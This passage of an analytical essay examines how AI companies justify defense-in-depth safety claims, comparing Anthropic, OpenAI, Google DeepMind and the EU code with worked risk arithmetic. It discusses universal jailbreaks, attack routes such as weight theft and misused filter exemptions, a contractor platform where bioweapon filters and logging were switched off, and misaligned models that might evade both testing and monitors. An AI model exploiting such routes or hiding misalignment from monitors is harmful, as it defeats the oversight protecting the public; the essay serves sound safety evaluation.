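Choosing a cautious value for every input also creates a margin, but its size is easy to lose track of. Doubling each of three inputs that are multiplied together multiplies the result by eight. Here that would turn 0.065 into 0.52 and block the release, though nobody had decided that a factor of eight was appropriate. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations could burden companies needlessly and amount to "crying wolf". If the developer uses best estimates throughout and applies one stated margin at the end, others can see how cautious the developer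 is being and debate whether that level is right.

The developer in the invented case could meet the 95% standard by strengthening its safeguards until the best estimate fell from 0.065 to 0.028. It could also meet the standard with its existing safeguards if further testing and expert work narrowed both uncertainties to a factor of 2 and left the best estimate unchanged. The combined factor would then be 2.7 and the top of the range 0.17.

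## Checking defense-in-depth claims in published safety frameworks

The developer in the worked example can say in advance what would block a release: an attack success rate above 0.06. In the invented case about harm, the limit was 0.2 added successes a year. AI companies seldom publish limits like these. In their frontier safety frameworks and risk reports, they mostly describe their safeguards and then give a verdict in words, such as "low". To judge a defense-in-depth claim, a reader has to work out how the company got from its test results to that verdict. Five questions help:

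1. Which variants did the company test?
2. Which rule did it use to combine the results, or which one does its reasoning imply?
3. Which attacker did it have in mind, with what skill, money and time?
4. What does it know about how often the safeguards fail together?
5. What would make it change its verdict?

The developer in the worked example tested all three variants and bases its verdict on the deployed product's rate of 0.045, which already includes joint failures. Its answer to the third question is weak because its test attacks were a fixed list of 200 requests. When a skilled red team succeeded on 30% of the same goals, that rate exceeded the limit and the developer had to change its verdict.

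### OpenAI's scores before and after mitigation

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, was unusually clear about which test results determined deployment, further development and security. OpenAI scored each model before and after mitigation as low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its scores after mitigation were medium or below, and could continue developing it only if they were high or below. A high score before mitigation required OpenAI to tighten its security.

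The two scores therefore served different decisions, and averaging them would have helped with neither. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without its filters, so security decisions should be based on the score before mitigation. The score after mitigation is the right guide to release, because customers use the model with its safeguards in place.

A model's overall score was the score of its highest category. This rule took the worst case across kinds of harm but not across model variants, so good safeguards could still lower the score. A low score for persuasion could not offset a high one for biology, as it can in an index that averages its tests. But a score measured after mitigation can understate the risk if the attack used to test the safeguards was weak.

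In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the paired scores with two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and a separate judgment on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Readers can now learn that a model has reached the High threshold and that OpenAI considers its safeguards sufficient, but they no longer get a grade for the remaining risk. OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026.

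### Anthropic's obstacles

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why the company did not express this standard as a number. Anthropic lacked solid real-world statistics for estimating the chance that AI would help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the expected damage. It instead adopted a "largely qualitative" standard of finding the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way.

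Anthropic had in mind attackers with a basic scientific background who need detailed help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works once is of little use to them, so they need a universal one that keeps working and doesn't make the answers much worse.

Anthropic's best evidence came from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, four answered all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Fifty hours is less than the two weeks or more that the novice in Clymer and colleagues' paper spends on an attempt, but the four were more skilled than a novice.

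Even people who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth. This is encouraging because, in the uplift model, a delay that recurs with every request protects much better than one that ends when the attacker finds a jailbreak.

Anthropic also compared the jailbroken answers with those of a helpful-only model, scoring both for the details they contained. The jailbroken answers earned about 69% as many points, averaged over the eight questions. They scored slightly higher on one question (4.8 points against 4.4), although Anthropic describes the helpful-only scores as consistently much higher. Part of the gap arose because people moved to the next question as soon as they reached the passing score.

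The main weakness of this evidence is that the challenge and the product used different filters. Anthropic warned that its production filters were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to beat. It also tested pre-release versions of the production system through its staff, outside partners and a bug bounty, which pays people to report jailbreaks. These tests found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had fixes for all of them.

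A reader could not have judged the strength of Anthropic's safeguards by counting the layers. In October 2024, the company planned four: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a process for finding and fixing jailbreaks (Anthropic, 2026). The 2025 safeguards report included the slower monitoring, but by February 2026 Anthropic had made it a lower priority because the results were not useful enough to act on. Anthropic lists it again among the extra layers in Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Any of these lists could support a claim of defense in depth, but none shows what the monitoring caught that the filters missed.

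### Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that analyzes the residual risk for each threat, which it calls the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". The company must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

Anthropic no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". It recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For known chemical and biological weapons, the argument should show that using the product or stealing the weights will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will, and it says it cannot commit on its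 own to following its industry-wide recommendations. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that, under the original policy, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows how such an argument works. To assess the model's ability, the company relied partly on a trial with Claude Opus 4 in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used the model without safeguards scored 63%, while those who had only the internet scored 25%. The ratio, 2.53, was below the company's warning level of 2.8, and every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for its newer models and remained unsure how much risk they posed, so it treated them as needing the stronger safeguards.

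It then considered eight ways an attacker might get sustained help:

- using a publicly known universal jailbreak
- finding a private one
- getting a private one from somebody else
- misusing a trusted customer's exemption from the filters
- stealing the weights
- using a copy that another thief has shared
- asking questions that look harmless
- one route that the public version leaves out

Anthropic discussed the public jailbreak at length, explained why it thought the others were less likely, and concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible".

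This is close to taking the worst case over routes, and both approaches miss how the risks from unlikely routes add up. If each of the eight routes had a 1% chance of succeeding in a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be between 1% and 8%, depending on how much they overlapped. Anthropic published no probabilities for the routes, so readers cannot calculate the combined risk.

It did publish one relevant number. In 2025, it expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". Suppose that in the worked example such a jailbreak defeats every safeguard on one day in ten, so that the attack success rate on that day is 0.90. If attackers send equally many requests every day, the average is

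0.9 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.13.

It is 0.22 for one day in five. Both values are far above the limit of 0.06. Anthropic's case therefore depends more on its belief that attackers need help for months than on how few harmful requests succeed. Anthropic admits that someone might instead get a full plan in one session and carry it out without further help, and says it is less confident in its safeguards in that case.

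As of February, Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak in more than six months. But it had taken longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks it learned of privately.

The February report also has a useful answer to the fifth question. Anthropic lists seven kinds of change that it watches for, including evidence that attackers need less time with the model, leaked credentials from exempt customers, and signs that jailbreaks sell for more than its bug bounty payments, which went up to $45,000. The company also sends identical prompts to the cloud services that host its models to check that they all block the same content. But it doesn't specify the level at which any of these findings would change the verdict.

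### The route that was not on the list

While Anthropic was preparing that report, roughly 50,000 contractors who rated and tested its models were using platforms where its biological filters did not run. They had 133 million exchanges on those platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The company described the problem in August, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

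One setting, meant only for internal use, had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even low-skilled attackers. On this route, the filters and monitoring failed from a single cause and the access controls were weak, though a diagram of the safeguards would have shown all three as separate layers.

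Suppose filters and logging each have a 1% chance of being off on a given route. If the two are independent, both will be off on one route in 10,000. If one switch controls both, they will be off together on one route in 100, and multiplying the two probabilities would understate that frequency by a factor of 100. In the worked example, an attacker on a route with both off would face only the trained model, with a success rate of 0.18, three times the limit.

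Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the risk in practice, though the count leaves out anything the model failed to flag.

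The absence of misuse doesn't show that the safeguards worked, because most of them were off on this route. Anthropic concluded more broadly that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It corrected February's verdict from very low to low.

Checking that the filters agree across cloud services could not reveal a platform that nobody had thought to include, so the first thing to verify in a route-by-route argument is that the list of routes is complete. Access can also change quickly. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

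### Where Anthropic multiplies

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* contains two arguments that combine probabilities. One concerns attempts by well-funded teams, rather than novices, to develop novel weapons. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company estimates a 1–10% chance that each threat actor makes an attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt produces the weapon, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses or accidentally releases it.

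Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 per actor, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. With ten actors, the range is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest estimates thezvi reports.

Each factor is conditional on the one before it, so multiplying them follows the chain rule and does not assume independence. But the result reaches its extremes only if all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. If each range is a 90% range and the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the combined 90% range for ten actors is narrower, from about 1 in 5,900 to 1 in 170.

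A narrower range does not help if the inputs are wrong. In thezvi's view, the 5–20% looks far too low, especially for accidental release, and the chance of producing the weapon should depend on how much the AI helps. None of the three factors measures a safeguard, so the result describes the threat, not the residual risk.

The other argument is about misalignment, where a model acts on aims that its developers would reject. Anthropic divides this risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects the model's behavior broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. For each kind,

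risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated.

The company gives qualitative estimates for these factors. It considers unknown, broad misalignment very unlikely, but says safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe.

The last factor has to be conditional on the model having passed testing, like the filters' miss rate in the worked example. A model with unknown misalignment has, by definition, passed the tests for it, and whatever hid the problem from the tests may hide it from the monitors too. Suppose testing misses 1% of such models and monitoring normally misses 10% of harmful actions. Multiplying these rates gives 0.1%, but if monitoring misses 60% of the harmful actions of models that got past testing, the result is 0.6%. For this reason, thezvi doubts that safeguards would be even somewhat likely to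 work.

Several of Anthropic's claims also depend on the premise that its models are bad at acting covertly. The company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. The premise is therefore a common cause of failure, and adding more claims that depend on it would not strengthen the argument much.

### OpenAI's margins

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI also keeps the Preparedness Framework as its own policy. The newer document covers risks of severe harm, including incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In the uplift model's terms, this sets how large the damage D must be to count, but sets no threshold T for acceptable expected harm.

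OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by ability. For biological and chemical weapons, a Tier 2 model can help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat, and a Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a dangerous new one. OpenAI uses a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. It then considers the scale and probability of harm given the safeguards, adds "appropriate safety margins", and does not deploy the model if the residual risk is too high.

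As an example of a margin, OpenAI cites having treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. It also treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound, because better tools and prompts may reveal more capability later. These precautions about what the model can do are sensible, but they add no margin for safeguards that turn out weaker than the tests suggested. In the worked example, they would affect how the developer interprets the 0.90, but the release depends on the 0.045.

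OpenAI explains how it accepts risk but gives no formula for combining safeguards. Its evidence is in the system cards, where jailbreak scores often cover only the trained model and searches for universal jailbreaks provide more evidence about the product. For each model it approves, OpenAI records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make it unacceptable. A reader would need to see those conditions to answer the fifth question.

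### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without mitigations could cause severe harm. For biological and similar weapons, the first level is about a model helping actors with low to medium resources. Before launching a model that has reached a level, the company reviews a safety case, which it describes as showing how risks "have been reduced to manageable levels".

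When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported that the model had reached none of the critical levels. This verdict was based on the model's limited capabilities, so it is no evidence for defense in depth, even if Google's safeguards were also good. In Shah and colleagues' terms, it addresses whether safeguards are necessary but not whether they are sufficient. Better prompting or tools could overturn it by showing that the model was more capable than the tests suggested.

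### The answers side by side

| Question | Anthropic, 2025 safeguards report | Anthropic, 2026 Risk Reports | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants | Unguarded model, earlier filters, pre-release system | Unguarded model in capability trials; deployed filters in bug bounties | All three for some risks, across system cards and outside tests | Capability results decided the verdict |
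| Combining rule | None; significant obstacles on the likeliest paths | Known weapons: routes judged one at a time. Novel weapons and misalignment: multiplication | No formula; scale and probability of harm, safeguards and a margin | A safety case, needed only above a critical level |
| Attacker | People with basic science training, over weeks or months | The same, plus well-funded teams for novel weapons | Novices or experts, depending on the tier | Low to medium resources, for the first weapons level |
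| Joint failure | 4 of 339 red-teamers beat earlier filters on all eight questions | Private jailbreaks; one setting that disabled filters and logging | Searches for universal jailbreaks, by OpenAI and outsiders | Not needed for the verdict |
| What would overturn it | New jailbreaks or a changed threat, with no stated level | Seven kinds of change, with no stated level | Conditions recorded for each model | Evidence that the model reaches a critical level |

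All the companies describe an attacker, at least in outline. The joint-failure row is the weakest. The best evidence there comes from attacks on assembled systems, and none of the companies gives a figure for how often different layers miss the same attacks. The missing figure matters little if the end-to-end tests are strong, because their results already include that overlap.

Anthropic has tried to strengthen its own tests. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it says it met its goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that at least matches all its bug bounty participants combined. It compared the two on its biological filters between April and September 2026. The UK AI Security Institute would be a stronger comparison, since thezvi concludes from the August report that it is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

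### What the EU code asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is more specific than most company frameworks about how to judge risk from evidence. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter have to define in advance how they will use measurable tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Before going ahead, they compare each risk with that standard and consider the overall risk.

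Developers must include a safety margin when they compare a measured rate with a limit. The margin has to allow for growth in the model's abilities after the assessment, tests that understated the risk, and safeguards that attackers get around or disable. OpenAI's example omits the last of these. A developer with a measured rate of 0.045 and a limit of 0.06 would have to decide whether the difference of 0.015 is large enough.

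The Code leaves the size of the margin to the company. The developer in the invented case needed a factor of 7 to be 95% confident of staying under its limit, but another company could choose a smaller factor or describe its margin in words. Signatories must also explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why they accept a model's risks and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. These requirements cover the second and fifth questions on the checklist fairly well, but they cover joint failure only indirectly, through the margin for safeguards that fail.

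Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as well as weapons and loss of control. A reader who looks only at Anthropic's Risk Reports would miss this. The Risk Reports do not include cyberattacks among their core threats, which thezvi finds odd.

### What outside reviewers found

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Companies generally did not set numerical limits on acceptable risk or say at what capability level they would pause development. The scores measure the written frameworks, so a company could have good safeguards and still score badly.

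METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim in February that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic based that claim on what Claude Opus 4.6 could not do, rather than on safeguards. None of the 16 staff it surveyed thought the model could soon be made to replace an entry-level researcher. But the model scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, just above the 0.6 threshold where the test can no longer rule out that level of ability. Anthropic still considered full automation of its research far off, though it admitted that this was getting harder to show with concrete tests.

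METR's conclusion is about automated research, so it does not apply to the filters that stop people from misusing the models. But as with Gemini 3 Pro, a verdict based on what a model cannot do is not evidence for defense in depth, and the next model may have the missing ability.

Before publishing its August report, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section with access to internal documents and messages. According to The Next Web, the review described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the company's removal of an informative incident from the public version. Anthropic called the criticism fair. However, the review took 24 minutes, and the reviewer was one of Anthropic's own models assessing a report about similar models.

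Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when the Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review, but it had not done so for the August report when Anthropic published it.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic said on November 10 that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably did not meet the threshold. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, and whether it needs an outside review could depend on which models it covers.

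### Holistic judgment or explicit rules

Anthropic has practical reasons for preferring judgment. Tests become outdated, and a fixed test can miss a new danger or block a safe model. The company's first policy required it to repeat certain evaluations every three months. It once finished them three days late and said the extra time had improved them, because a strict deadline pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The policy also called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model trained with six times as much computing power became dangerous. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because it could not predict abilities that precisely.

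A rule about residual risk would have worse problems, because a company that promised to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below some number would be relying on the expert estimates in the previous section, which differed by large factors. Judgment also lets a company use evidence that a rule's writers did not anticipate. For example, Anthropic raised its verdict because of the contractor gap, even though it found no misuse.

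The critics reply that a company can change its judgment when the answer is inconvenient. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, the company said its models might provide significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording fits the threat better. That may be true, and thezvi considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about leaving out the others.

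The commentator thezvi wants companies to return to if-then commitments, in which a company says beforehand what it will do if a test gives a certain result, and does it even when it thinks the case should not count. thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since rules that could never be loosened would have to be lax from the start, and credits Anthropic and OpenAI with mostly good release decisions. But thezvi objects that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. When Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low", readers could not tell which decision the change should have affected.

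The two sides are partly talking about different numbers. Anthropic argues against a numerical standard because nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe, and it is probably right about that. But a company can measure how long skilled people need to break its product, how often its filters miss requests from a standard set, and how many days it takes to fix a jailbreak. Anthropic already publishes some of these figures. It could say, for instance, that it will restrict a model if experienced red-teamers find a universal jailbreak in under 20 hours, or if a public one goes unfixed for more than a week. Choosing those limits would still take judgment, but the company would have to make that judgment before it knew the results.
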